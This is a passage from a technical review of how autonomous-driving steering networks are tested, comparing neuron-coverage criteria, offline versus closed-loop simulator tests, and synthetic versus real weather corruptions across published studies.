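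The paper does not specify whether the random runs also reused altered images as starting points. If they did not, the guided images had accumulated more alterations, and those alone could explain many of the extra errors. The tool found more than four errors per original digit on average, so many of the 2,096 errors are probably variants of one another.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) concludes that searches designed to make a network fail probably found errors because they were looking for adversarial examples, not because of high coverage. Adversarial examples turn up almost everywhere in the space that the finer criteria divide into sections, while natural images occupy very little of it, so these searches will find failures in most places they look.

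### An experiment that raised coverage deliberately

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues used two standard methods of making adversarial examples, PGD and Carlini/Wagner. Both calculate how to change the pixels so that the network's error grows while the image changes little. The team added a term that rewards even activity across the neurons of a layer. For Carlini/Wagner, the search then looks for the change δ that minimises

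attack term + size of δ + λ · unevenness of the activations.

With λ at zero, the method ignores coverage. A higher λ makes it activate neurons that were inactive, which usually raises neuron coverage.

The team produced 2,095 test sets for eight networks by altering sets of 100 images. Six of the networks were classifiers of digits or small photographs, and two were steering models. For each network and attack method, the team calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of images the network got wrong at each of four activation thresholds, which gave 64 correlations.

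Only two of the 64 correlations were strongly positive, which the team defined as 0.7 or higher, and both came from the same digit classifier with the Carlini/Wagner method. Thirty-three were negative. On average, the attacks succeeded on 65% of the images when λ was zero, 53% when it was 1 and 35% when it was 100,000.

The falling success rate is evidence against the second claim, because a search that must also raise coverage has less freedom to cause errors. It is weaker evidence against the first, because the high-coverage sets came from searches that put less weight on causing errors and might have contained fewer errors regardless of coverage.

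Harel-Canada and colleagues also tested whether raising coverage skews the outputs. They took 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them to raise neuron coverage by about 40%. The classifier then labelled 45% of the altered images as 8. Images of an 8 already activated more neurons than images of most other digits, so altering other digits so that the network classified them as 8 was an easy way to raise coverage.

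The skew towards 8 shows that higher coverage can make predictions more biased, but this result may not be general. The paper's abstract states that higher coverage leads to more biased predictions, but the correlation between coverage and the evenness of the outputs was slightly positive when averaged over the networks, for every threshold and both attack methods.

### What the steering models showed

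The two steering models in that experiment were versions of DAVE-2 that Pei and colleagues had used for DeepXplore. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested them on Udacity's road images. The table gives the correlations between neuron coverage and steering errors.

| Model and attack | Threshold 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, Carlini/Wagner | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.21 |
| DAVE-2, PGD | 0.30 | −0.16 | −0.45 | −0.34 |
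| DAVE-2 variant, PGD | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

(The paper gives no values for the variant with Carlini/Wagner, probably because the share of errors did not vary.)

These figures do not support the idea that higher coverage exposes more steering errors. They are also weak evidence for the opposite, because the method barely changed DAVE-2's coverage, and comparing sets with nearly the same coverage cannot show much about its effect. At a threshold of 0.2, coverage rose on average from 13.3% to only about 13.9%, and at 0.5 and 0.75 it fell.

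The team's method of counting steering errors adds more uncertainty. They divided the range from −25 to 25 degrees into 25 intervals of 2 degrees and counted an error when the model's angle fell in a different interval from the human driver's. A difference of 0.2 degrees can therefore count as an error (human 0.9, model 1.1) while a difference of 1.8 degrees does not (human 1.1, model 2.9). The count also includes images on which the model was already wrong before the attack. There may be many such images, since good models from the Udacity challenge have a typical error of about 2 degrees on this scale.

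The results for realism are clearer. The team measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from two sets of images. A higher FID means the altered images look less like the originals. With PGD and a threshold of 0.2, the correlation between coverage and FID was 0.97 for DAVE-2 and 0.78 for its variant, so the sets with higher coverage tended to be less realistic. With Carlini/Wagner, the correlation for DAVE-2 at the same threshold was −0.22. Eight of the 32 correlations in the paper's table are slightly negative, although Harel-Canada and colleagues write that raising coverage invariably raises FID.

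They also ran the published versions of DeepXplore and DeepTest on digits and road images. With DeepXplore, higher neuron coverage was not strongly correlated with more errors, more realistic images or more evenly spread outputs. With DeepTest, it was strongly correlated only with more evenly spread outputs, and only at an activation threshold of 0.5. Many of the tools' road images were completely white but were still labelled with the original steering angles.

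DeepTest's settings allow two transformations to turn an entire image white. If the tool adds 100 to every pixel value and then multiplies by 3, even a black pixel reaches 300, above the maximum of 255. If the white image activates a new neuron, DeepTest keeps it as a test.

Toohey, Raunak and Binkley (2021) studied how realistic transformations affect the neuron coverage and output of a trained driving network. Realistic images remove one of the main objections to the adversarial experiments. But a changed output is not always an error, so a link between coverage and changed outputs would not prove that coverage finds faults.

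There is little direct evidence on steering. Neither DeepTest nor Harel-Canada and colleagues compared how many separate steering faults coverage guidance and random alteration find with the same testing effort. The larger numbers in this debate, including DeepHunter's, come from tests of classifiers.

### Coverage, robustness and retraining

In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) tested whether coverage helps to improve a network, which is a different goal from finding its errors. Using eight models and three datasets, they generated images that gave different levels of coverage, retrained the models on them and measured accuracy on adversarial examples. Accuracy did not rise steadily with coverage.

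Yan and colleagues also compared coverage-guided tools with PGD and Carlini/Wagner, which use gradients and ignore coverage. The coverage-guided tools usually made larger, visible changes to the images. They liken these images to inputs that violate a program's requirements, for which a wrong answer may not be a fault in the program.

Models retrained on images from a coverage-guided tool became more robust to that tool's images but not to PGD, a gradient method. Retraining on PGD's images improved robustness to PGD but not to the coverage-guided tools. These tools therefore find some weaknesses that retraining on PGD's images doesn't fix. They may find them because of the alterations they use, such as blur or rotation, rather than because of the coverage score.

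A replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), extended the work to nine models and four datasets and tested this explanation. It restricted the coverage-driven tools to transformations that a gradient method can also handle. Retraining on gradient-based examples still did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven tools had found, so the type of transformation is not the whole explanation. However, the replication also confirmed that the gradient methods were more effective overall, both at uncovering defects and at improving robustness.

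The practical lesson for a steering model is to retrain it on the kind of alteration that caused the errors, then test it on other kinds. Errors on foggy images are a reason to add foggy images to the training data, regardless of how the coverage score changes.

### Why coverage can rise without finding faults

**Neuron coverage can reach its maximum while many errors remain unfound.** In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) reached 100% neuron coverage of LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, with two images. They counted a neuron as covered if its output exceeded zero, which was true of most neurons for nearly every image. They then found many more errors, but the score could not rise any further.

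A higher threshold delays this but makes the score harder to interpret. At a threshold of 0.75, Pei and colleagues measured neuron coverage of only 57.7% to 83.6% after running 10,000 test images through three digit classifiers. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, calculated neuron coverage for ten classifiers of different depths. The next table shows two of them.

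| Network | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 7 layers | 82.6% | 70.5% | 64.3% |
| ResNet, 54 layers | 99.95% | 83.8% | 20.4% |

Each network's test images stayed the same, but the deeper network went from having the higher score to having the lower one. A target such as "90% neuron coverage" therefore has no fixed meaning, and a tester cannot use it to compare two steering models.

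Larger test sets tend to have both higher coverage and more steering errors. If a steering model fails on 4% of the images in a recording, and a tester draws three random sets of different sizes from it, the largest set will on average contain the most failures.

| Images in the set | Neuron coverage | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 4 |
| 500 | 48% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 52% | 40 |

In this invented example, coverage and errors both rise because the image set grows, although the tester ignored coverage when choosing the images. Only a comparison of sets of equal size can show whether coverage adds any information.

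**Spoiled images can make coverage and errors appear linked.** An image that has turned white or no longer shows the road may both raise coverage and cause a large change in steering.

**Adversarial examples are a poor way to judge coverage criteria.** Many researchers have judged a criterion by whether its score rose when they added adversarial examples. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier studies found a positive correlation between coverage and misclassifications when the test sets contained adversarial examples, but no significant correlation in natural test sets. A criterion can therefore respond to calculated pixel changes and still be useless for finding the natural conditions, such as a rainy bend, in which a steering model fails.

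Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested five networks on natural images from four collections and found no correlation between coverage and faults. Because similar images often fail for the same reason, they grouped wrong predictions by image features and type of mistake, then counted each group as one fault, so a thousand nearly identical failures in fog might count as a single fault.

### Replies in defence of coverage

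Defenders of coverage can answer that most of the negative results concern neuron coverage, the simplest criterion. Ma and colleagues argue that detecting subtle defects requires a criterion sensitive to small differences in activation. Sekhon and Fleming propose a criterion based on groups of three neurons, two in one layer and one in the next. It measures how many of the possible combinations of active and inactive neurons the tests have produced. Ten random digit images scored 8.9% on this criterion and 30.5% on neuron coverage. After 550 guided tests, the scores were 31% and 98.5%.

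The new criterion leaves more room for improvement, but that doesn't prove it finds more faults. In the same experiment, 483 of the 550 tests (87.8%) made the networks disagree. The paper compares this with rates of 11% or less for earlier tools, which used different searches and different definitions of an error. It does not include a random search with the same brightness changes. In the DeepHunter experiment, k-multisection coverage found about half as many errors as neuron coverage, even though it is a much finer measure.

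Others defend coverage as a measure of a test set's variety. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) identifies the neurons that matter most to a network's decisions and uses them to assess how much the content of the test images varies. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of a search, but they do not call it useless, and their position is compatible with uses of this kind.

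The best recent evidence on whether coverage tracks the variety of a test set comes from language models. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage criteria on five models built on the transformer, the design behind current chatbots. The criteria tracked variety in 26 of 33 cases by one measure and 30 of 33 by another. But texts that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than texts with harmless noise, so nearly all of the increase came from the texts being new, not from the errors.

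Ren and colleagues also found that guiding the search by coverage produced slightly more adversarial examples. The increase is 4.56% in the paper's abstract and 3.35% in its introduction. Both figures are far below DeepHunter's fivefold increase, but the two studies used different networks, alterations and searches.

The defence based on variety still faces a conflicting result, because Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and variety in natural images. Part of the disagreement may come from how each team measured variety. Aghababaeyan and colleagues had the most success with geometric diversity, which doesn't use the network under test at all. A separate image-recognition network, VGG-16, turns each image into a row of numbers. If V is the table of these rows, the score is

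G = det(V · Vᵀ),

which is the square of the volume that the rows span. With two images and two numbers per image, this is the square of an area:

| First image | Second image | G |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.01 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |

Geometric diversity was positively correlated with faults and took less time to calculate than the coverage criteria. However, its score is zero if the test set contains duplicates, and the set must contain fewer images than the number of features VGG-16 extracts from each image. For road recordings, a tester would first have to remove nearly identical consecutive images. It is also unproven whether geometric diversity finds more steering faults, because the team tested it only on classifiers.

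### How to run a fair comparison

A tester can check both claims on a steering model with existing tools. For the first claim, the tester draws random sets from a pool of valid altered images, for example 200 sets of 500 images each, with the same mix of fog, rain and other alterations in every set. The tester then calculates the coverage and the number of distinct faults for each set, and the correlation between the two across all sets. Differences in set size or type of alteration can't produce the correlation, because both are the same for every set.

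For the second claim, run a coverage-guided search and a random search under the same conditions:

1. **Match the alterations.** Use the same seed images, transformations and settings. The random search must also reuse altered images, so that both searches accumulate the same number of changes per image.
2. **Match the cost.** Allow the same computing time, and report the number of images as well. If coverage calculations take up 80% of a guided search, roughly the share that Yuan and colleagues measured, a random search could run about five times as many images in the same time.
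3. **Check validity during the search.** Reject an image before the search can use it as a starting point. Otherwise one search may spend most of its time on white images.
4. **Count distinct faults.** Group errors that occur on the same stretch of road, under the same kind of alteration and to the same side. Set this rule before looking at the results.
5. **Repeat both searches.** Both involve chance, so run each one 20 times or more and compare the full range of results.
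6. **Add a search that aims directly at errors.** It could keep the images that change the steering most. If it finds more distinct faults than the coverage-guided search, coverage is unnecessary for this purpose.

The next table shows how the order of two searches can change. The numbers are invented.

| | Coverage-guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 500 | 500 |
| Reported errors | 180 | 110 |
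| Errors on valid images | 70 | 95 |
| Distinct faults | 8 | 11 |

The guided search produces more reported errors than the random search, but fewer once the tester removes invalid images. The final difference of three faults could be due to chance. If 20 random searches found between 6 and 14 faults each, it would not be unusual for the guided search to find 8.

The tester should also choose the activation threshold in advance, using a different recording. With four thresholds to choose from, one may make coverage look useful by chance.

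## From a wrong steering angle to a car leaving its lane

Whether a steering error takes a car out of its lane depends on how large the error is, how long it lasts, and whether the model corrects it.

### How far an error moves the car

Take a car that travels at 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second, with a model that processes 20 images per second. The car covers one metre per image. If it points e degrees away from the direction of the road, then

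sideways movement = distance travelled · sin(e).

| Heading error | Duration | Sideways movement | Largest error on any image | Average error over 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree, always to the right | 60 images (3 seconds) | 1.05 m | 1 degree | 1 degree |
| 10 degrees | 1 image | 0.17 m | 10 degrees | 0.17 degrees |
| 1 degree, to a random side each time | 60 images (3 seconds) | about 0.14 m | 1 degree | 1 degree |

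A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres to spare on each side, so only the constant 1-degree error takes it over the line. A test with a limit of 5 degrees per image would catch only the 10-degree error. Averaging the error over three seconds would rank the constant error above the 10-degree one, but would score the constant and random errors the same, because the average doesn't account for direction.

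Steering errors grow faster than heading errors. A car with its front wheels at the wrong angle follows a curve, so its heading gets worse the longer the wheels stay there. For a small steering error δ in radians, a wheelbase L and a distance s, the sideways movement is roughly

y = δ · s² / (2L).

With a wheelbase of 2.7 metres, a constant error of 0.1 degrees at the front wheels moves the car 1.2 metres sideways in three seconds. The same error is about 1.5 degrees at the steering wheel, which is probably well within DeepTest's tolerance. An error of 10 degrees at the front wheels for a single image would leave the car pointing 3.7 degrees off course if the wheels could turn instantly. Real wheels take time to turn, so the car would veer less, but the model would still have to steer back.

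Whether it does so depends on how it reacts when the car is off-centre. Suppose a constant 1-degree heading error pushes the car 1.75 centimetres to the right with every image, and the model removes a share k of the existing offset each time:

new offset = old offset + 1.75 cm − k · old offset

The offset stops growing at 1.75 cm / k. With k = 0.1, the car settles 17.5 centimetres from the centre. With k = 0.01, its offset approaches 1.75 metres, passing 1.5 metres after just under ten seconds.

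An offline test cannot distinguish these two models if a competent driver recorded all the images near the lane centre, where both make the same error. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes this as a difference between the situations an expert driver encounters and those the system's own driving leads to. Another survey, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), concludes that offline tests cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover.

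### Three Udacity models in a simulator

In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues tested Autumn and Chauffeur both offline and online in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. In 2021, Ul Haq and colleagues added a third Udacity model, Komanda, and compared the two kinds of test in 90 scenarios. Each scenario has up to 32 settings, such as road shape, weather and speed, and the 90 scenarios cover every pair of values.

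For the offline test, the simulator produced images along the road and calculated the correct steering angle for each. A model failed this test if its average error over the scenario reached 0.1, which the team took to be 2.5 degrees. For the closed-loop test, the model drove the same scenario and failed if the car moved about a metre or more from the lane centre.

| Model | Passed both | Passed offline, failed in closed loop | Failed offline, passed in closed loop | Failed both |
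|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

Offline testing missed 150 of the 224 closed-loop failures. In one scenario, the steering-angle error was below 1 degree on every image, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre.

Ul Haq and colleagues state in their abstract that large offline errors always led to safety violations. Their table shows 76 offline failures, two of which did not lead to a violation. Both were barely over the offline limit and barely under the closed-loop limit. They explain that the road was too short for the car to drift any further.

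These figures make an offline failure look like a better predictor than it was, because the models failed 83% of all closed-loop tests. The closed-loop failure rate was 97% for scenarios the models had failed offline and 77% for those they had passed.

The 2.5-degree limit is also questionable. The team calculated it as the error that would move a car one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. This holds for a car travelling in a straight line 2.5 degrees off course. If the front wheels were off by 2.5 degrees, the car would follow a curve and move about four metres sideways. If the steering wheel were off by 2.5 degrees, the car would move less than 30 centimetres. The number of missed failures therefore depends partly on a doubtful conversion. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving the limit changes the counts but not the conclusion that offline testing is too optimistic.

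They had also checked whether the simulator's images were a fair substitute for real ones. They matched 92 simulated drives with stretches of Udacity's test recording that had similar steering angles, and compared each model's average error on the two. The mean difference was 0.027 for Autumn, 0.023 for Komanda and 0.080 for Chauffeur. Chauffeur did clearly worse on the simulated images in about a third of the pairs, so the simulator's graphics may have caused some of its failures.

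### The search for conditions where offline testing is enough

A closed-loop test took up to 20 to 30 minutes per scenario. If the team could identify conditions in which both tests gave the same result, testers could skip the slow one there. They searched for such conditions in three steps:

1. Use the 90 scenarios to find the settings most closely linked to agreement between the tests.
2. Run more scenarios with different values of those settings, and let a rule-learning program derive rules such as "if the road is curved, the results disagree".
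3. Test each rule on new scenarios until its accuracy is known to within about 10 percentage points.

The whole study used more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. The best rule for predicting agreement, which applied to Chauffeur on straight roads with paved surroundings, was right 71% of the time. The other rules for agreement were right 55% to 61% of the time, too rarely to justify skipping a closed-loop test.

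Disagreement between offline and closed-loop results was easier to predict. Autumn's results disagreed in 95% of the scenarios on curved roads, so a tester can run its closed-loop tests on those roads first. But the rules for predicting disagreement had little in common across the three models, so a tester would have to repeat the search for rules with every new model.

### A replication that looks at the last three seconds

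Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, raised two objections to the comparison. The offline images came from a drive by the simulator's autopilot, which stayed on course, so the images did not show what the model saw just before it left the lane. Averaging the error over a whole scenario also hides short errors. A model that is 10 degrees off for three seconds of a one-minute drive, and perfect for the rest, has an average error of only 0.5 degrees.

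The team repeated the comparison with a Donkey Car (a small radio-controlled car) and a simulated copy of it. They trained new versions of Autumn and Chauffeur for an 11-metre track and altered the camera images in 18 ways while the models drove. The car left the track in every drive with altered images.

For each failure, they took the 63 images from the preceding three seconds. They matched each image with the most similar training image from the same part of the track and used the human's steering angle for that training image as the correct angle. The limit was again an average error of 0.1.

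| Car and model | Failures detected offline | Good driving passed offline | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, Autumn | 16 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 94% |
| Simulated, Chauffeur | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 100% |
| Physical, Autumn | 16 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 83% |
| Physical, Chauffeur | 18 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 86% |

(One row of the paper's table gives the physical Chauffeur two missed failures, but its column totals and the text give none.)

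The offline test missed 20 of the 36 failures in simulation when Stocco and colleagues averaged over whole laps, as in the original study, but only two when they used the three-second window and matched images. The model's outputs therefore contained the errors, but the original scoring method had hidden them.

The replication found, as Ul Haq and colleagues did, that simulated and real images lead to similar offline errors. In simulation, every offline failure came with a closed-loop failure. On the physical car, however, nine of the 36 samples of good driving failed the offline test. In one case, the human took a bend with a moderate steering angle and Autumn turned the wheels almost fully, but the car stayed on the track.

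The high agreement is of limited use to a tester, because someone has to run the closed-loop test to find out which three seconds to examine. The method can therefore explain a failure but not predict one from a stored recording. The car also left the track in every drive with altered images, so a score that only detected altered images and ignored the steering would have reached 100% agreement.

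Both studies fit the example with the two values of k. A model's errors can become large once the car has drifted, and a recording of good driving contains few images of that situation.

### Newer systems that output a path

Stocco and colleagues also describe a 2018 study in which Codevilla and colleagues used the CARLA simulator and found that offline error was not correlated with driving quality, and that two models with similar errors could drive very differently.

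The same problem affects planners that output a path instead of a steering angle. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for such planners in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* They report a correlation of −0.36 across seven planners between distance from the human's path and closed-loop driving score, but the seven pairs of values in their table give a correlation of −0.14. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero with so few planners.

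A different offline score correlated much better with the closed-loop score, at 0.90 across eight systems. It checks whether a predicted four-second path would cause a collision or leave the road, and how much progress the car would make. Some systems still ranked differently on the two scores. SafeDrive, a very cautious planner, came third offline but fifth in closed loop, where slow driving lowers the score.

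*DriveE2E* (2025) reports a similar pattern on difficult, varied scenarios. The model with the largest offline error also drove worst, but two others ranked differently on offline error than on driving. Wang and colleagues cite work from Waymo that found a regular relationship between offline error and closed-loop failures within one family of designs, but not across families. Offline scores are therefore safer for comparing two versions of one model than for choosing between unrelated models.

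### Altering images while the model drives

A tester can check whether an alteration makes a car leave its lane by applying it to each simulated camera image before the image reaches the model. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) introduces PerturbationDrive, a tool that does this.

A simulator that produces 30 images per second leaves 33.3 milliseconds to alter each one. Most alterations took less than 10 milliseconds, but zoom blur took 95.6, so the team left it out. At 72 km/h, a car travels 1.9 metres in 95.6 milliseconds and may leave the road because the image arrived late, regardless of what the image shows. Baresi and colleagues replaced their diffusion models with small, fast networks to avoid such delays. The 33.3-millisecond limit assumes that the steering model takes almost no time to run,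 so a slower model leaves less time for the alteration.

**Consistency between images.** *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes a newer version of the tool that lays recorded rain, snow or smoke over the camera images. It keeps the recording in step with the simulator, so a snowflake continues to fall from one image to the next. It can also imitate drops that land on the lens and slide across it. If a tool scattered new snow at random over every image, the steering errors might partly cancel out, as in the random case in the first table. A drop that hides the same lane marking for two seconds is more likely to make the car drift steadily to one side.

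The tool changes only the image, so the tyres grip as well when it adds snow as they do in sunshine. The tester can therefore attribute a new failure to the model's reaction to the image. Passing such a test provides no evidence about how the model would drive on a slippery road.

### Which alterations caused failures

Lambertenghi and colleagues searched the literature and found 38 kinds of image alteration. They removed rotation, shear, reflection and two kinds based on generative models because the resulting images often didn't show a valid road scene. Removing zoom blur as well left 32 kinds. They set the maximum strength of each just below the point at which they could no longer understand the scene, and divided the range into five levels.

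They tested SegFormer, a segmentation network, offline and scored it by how much its output overlapped with the correct pixel labels. They tested a version of DAVE-2 that controls both steering and speed in closed loop, in the Udacity and Donkey Car simulators. In each simulator, DAVE-2 made 50 drives per alteration, at five strengths on each of ten roads. Without alterations, it completed every road.

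| Alteration | SegFormer overlap (normally 0.66) | DAVE-2 drives completed, Udacity | DAVE-2 drives completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Blending two parts of the image | 0.41 | 54% | 90% |
| Swapped or inverted colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Phase scrambling (distorts the image's frequency pattern) | 0.50 | 56% | 46% |
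| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Shifted image | not tested | 20% | 64% |

Impulse noise badly damaged SegFormer's output but hardly affected DAVE-2's driving. Snow did little damage to SegFormer's output, but it made DAVE-2 leave the road in 35 of 50 drives in the Udacity simulator. These differences don't show the effect of closed-loop testing by itself, because the two systems do different jobs and the team tested neither one both offline and in closed loop. A direct comparison would also run DAVE-2 offline on the same altered images.

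The differences between the simulators are easier to interpret, because the task and the type of model are the same in both. Udacity's simulator models friction at the wheels, while Donkey Car's calculates the car's movement directly from the commands. Lambertenghi and colleagues think this explains why the car failed more often in Udacity's. They also trained DAVE-2 separately for each simulator, so the two versions may have had different weaknesses. Under either explanation, a failure in one simulator is weak evidence of how the car would behave in the other.

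Increased colour saturation caused 27 failures in the Donkey Car simulator, and in all of them the car ran out of time rather than leaving the road. An offline test of the steering angle would miss these failures because it doesn't measure speed, which DAVE-2 also controls. The car could also drive poorly without failing. With Gaussian noise, it completed 86% of its drives in the Udacity simulator, but its sideways jitter on those completed drives rose from 2.8% to 44.8%.

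Closed-loop testing doesn't solve the problem of invalid images. Shifting an image changes the car's apparent direction, which could make even a perfect model steer off the road. This may partly explain the low completion rate for shifted images.

### Retraining for unseen weather

The team then used the alterations for training. DAVE-2 drove along two new roads with altered images, while a conventional controller that had data on the course calculated the correct commands in the background. The team trained the model on this data for one pass, then tested it on other roads in Udacity's simulated weather.

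| Weather | Failed drives before | Failed drives after |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5 | 3 |
| Dawn | 6 | 5 |
| Dark, overcast | 7 | 2 |
| Rain | 8 | 3 |
| Snow | 9 | 3 |
| Moonlight | 11 | 3 |
| Starlight | 11 | 3 |
| Fog | 12 | 6 |

(Lambertenghi and colleagues mention 15 test roads, but most of their success rates correspond to 14. For dark weather before retraining, they give a rate of 5%, although seven failures on 14 roads would be 50%.)

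Failures in the seven kinds of bad weather and poor light fell from 64 to 25. The drop in failures in rain is the best evidence that the gain carries over to new conditions, because rain was not among the 32 alterations. The alterations did include fog and snow, but as simple filters rather than the simulator's versions.

The alterations may not account for all of the improvement. The model also trained on two additional roads, and it had fewer failures in clear weather too. The controller also supplied correct commands for positions DAVE-2 had drifted into, so the new training data included examples of recovery. Retraining a second copy on the same two roads with unaltered images would show how much the alterations added. The retrained model also drove less smoothly in clear weather, where its jitter rose from 2.3% to 5.2%.

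SegFormer's overlap also rose after a training pass on altered images, from 0.37 to 0.52 in fog and from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain.

### What an offline result allows a tester to say

A tester who has only stored images can still look for errors that are likely to accumulate. The simplest way is to add up the signed errors over a few seconds, so that left and right errors cancel. The tester can also use images that imitate a car away from the lane centre, like those NVIDIA made for training DAVE-2, to check whether the model steers back.

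| Offline result | Reasonable statement | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A large error on one image | The model reacts wrongly to this image | Whether the next images correct it |
| Errors to the same side for several seconds | The car would probably drift, by roughly the calculated distance | Whether the model would steer back |
| Small errors on images from the lane centre | The model steers acceptably near the recorded path | Whether small errors accumulate |
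| Small errors on centred and displaced images | The model also steers back from the tested positions | Whether it does so at speed, with delays and real vehicle physics |

A closed-loop test with the same alteration is worth running after an offline failure, and an offline pass does not make it unnecessary. In Ul Haq and colleagues' experiment, 150 of the 194 offline passes came from scenarios where the car strayed too far from the centre of its lane.

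## From altered images and simulators to real roads

A closed-loop simulator test shows whether a steering error takes a virtual car out of its lane. To apply that result to a real road, testers must assume that artificial weather affects the model as real weather does, and that a simulated car behaves like a physical one. Researchers have tested these assumptions separately. Official crash investigations add some evidence about camera-based driving on public roads.

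### Artificial and real bad weather

Many robustness tests use Common Corruptions, a standard set of 15 image alterations that includes noise, blur, snow, frost, fog and brightness, each at five strengths. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network's performance on these alterations predicts its performance in real bad weather, in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They used segmentation networks in 26 combinations of design and size, trained on 2,975 photographs of streets in Germany and neighbouring countries, taken in ordinary weather.

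The team scored every network on 500 further photographs with the synthetic corruptions at medium strength, and on ACDC, a collection of driving photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two scores rise and fall together across the networks, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation | Correlation squared |
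|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.58 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.75 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.46 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 0.12 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 0.07 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable substitute overall but not for every condition. Synthetic snow best predicted how networks ranked in real snow, although the two look quite different to a person. An alteration can therefore be useful for comparing networks without being realistic.

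The result for night is weak because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter. DeepTest's brightness settings have the same limitation. The fog corruption ignores distance, unlike the physical fog formula, and the team plans to repeat the analysis with corruptions that account for distance. The set contains no rain, so the study has no direct comparison for it.

With only 26 networks, a correlation of 0.349 is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.65, and one of 0.680 with a true value from 0.40 to 0.85. The apparent advantage of frost over fog as a substitute for real fog could therefore be due to chance. These ranges are probably too narrow, because many of the networks are different sizes of the same design.

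### Ranking models and predicting failures

A high correlation means that networks that do well on synthetic images also tend to do well on real ones, but they may still fail in different places. In this invented example, two steering models drive along ten stretches of road.

| | Stretches failed in synthetic fog | Stretches failed in real fog |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 2 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Model B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |

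Model A does better than model B in both synthetic and real fog, and the numbers of failures are roughly the same in both. But the synthetic fog test reveals none of the three failures A has in real fog and only one of B's six. A developer with only one steering model has no other model to compare it with and needs to know where it will fail.

ACDC pairs each bad-weather photograph with one of the same place in normal conditions, so a tester could add fog to the clear photograph and check whether the network makes the same mistakes as on the real foggy one.

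Earlier work on image classifiers was less encouraging: *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori and colleagues, 2020) found that robustness to synthetic alterations rarely carried over to natural changes in the images. Both results can be right because the studies measured different things. Taori and colleagues looked for robustness beyond what each classifier's accuracy on ordinary images would predict. Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores, so a network that is better at segmentation in general will score higher in both synthetic and real bad weather. They do not report how well accuracy in clear weather alone would have predicted the ACDC scores.

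*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same research group, repeats the claim that synthetic corruptions can stand in for real changes. It also finds some correlation between a segmentation network's accuracy on ordinary images and its accuracy on corrupted ones, which makes this explanation more plausible.

None of these studies tested steering. Impulse noise badly degraded a segmentation network's performance in Lambertenghi and colleagues' experiment but hardly affected DAVE-2's driving, so the coefficients for segmentation may not hold for steering models.

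### A small car and its simulated copy

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a physical car with a simulated one. They used a one-sixteenth-scale Donkey Car on an indoor track 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide. For the simulator, they copied the room and track from a high-resolution photograph and matched the virtual camera's height, field of view and frame rate to the real camera's.

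The car drove at up to 1.4 metres per second and recorded 21 images per second, so it moved up to about 7 centimetres between images. Enlarged sixteen times, that is just over a metre, the distance a full-size car covers in the same time at about 80 km/h. A real car's weight and tyre grip do not scale in the same way. The enlarged track would be about 8 metres wide, with the car driving along the middle, so a failure in this experiment is more like leaving a two-lane road than leaving a lane.

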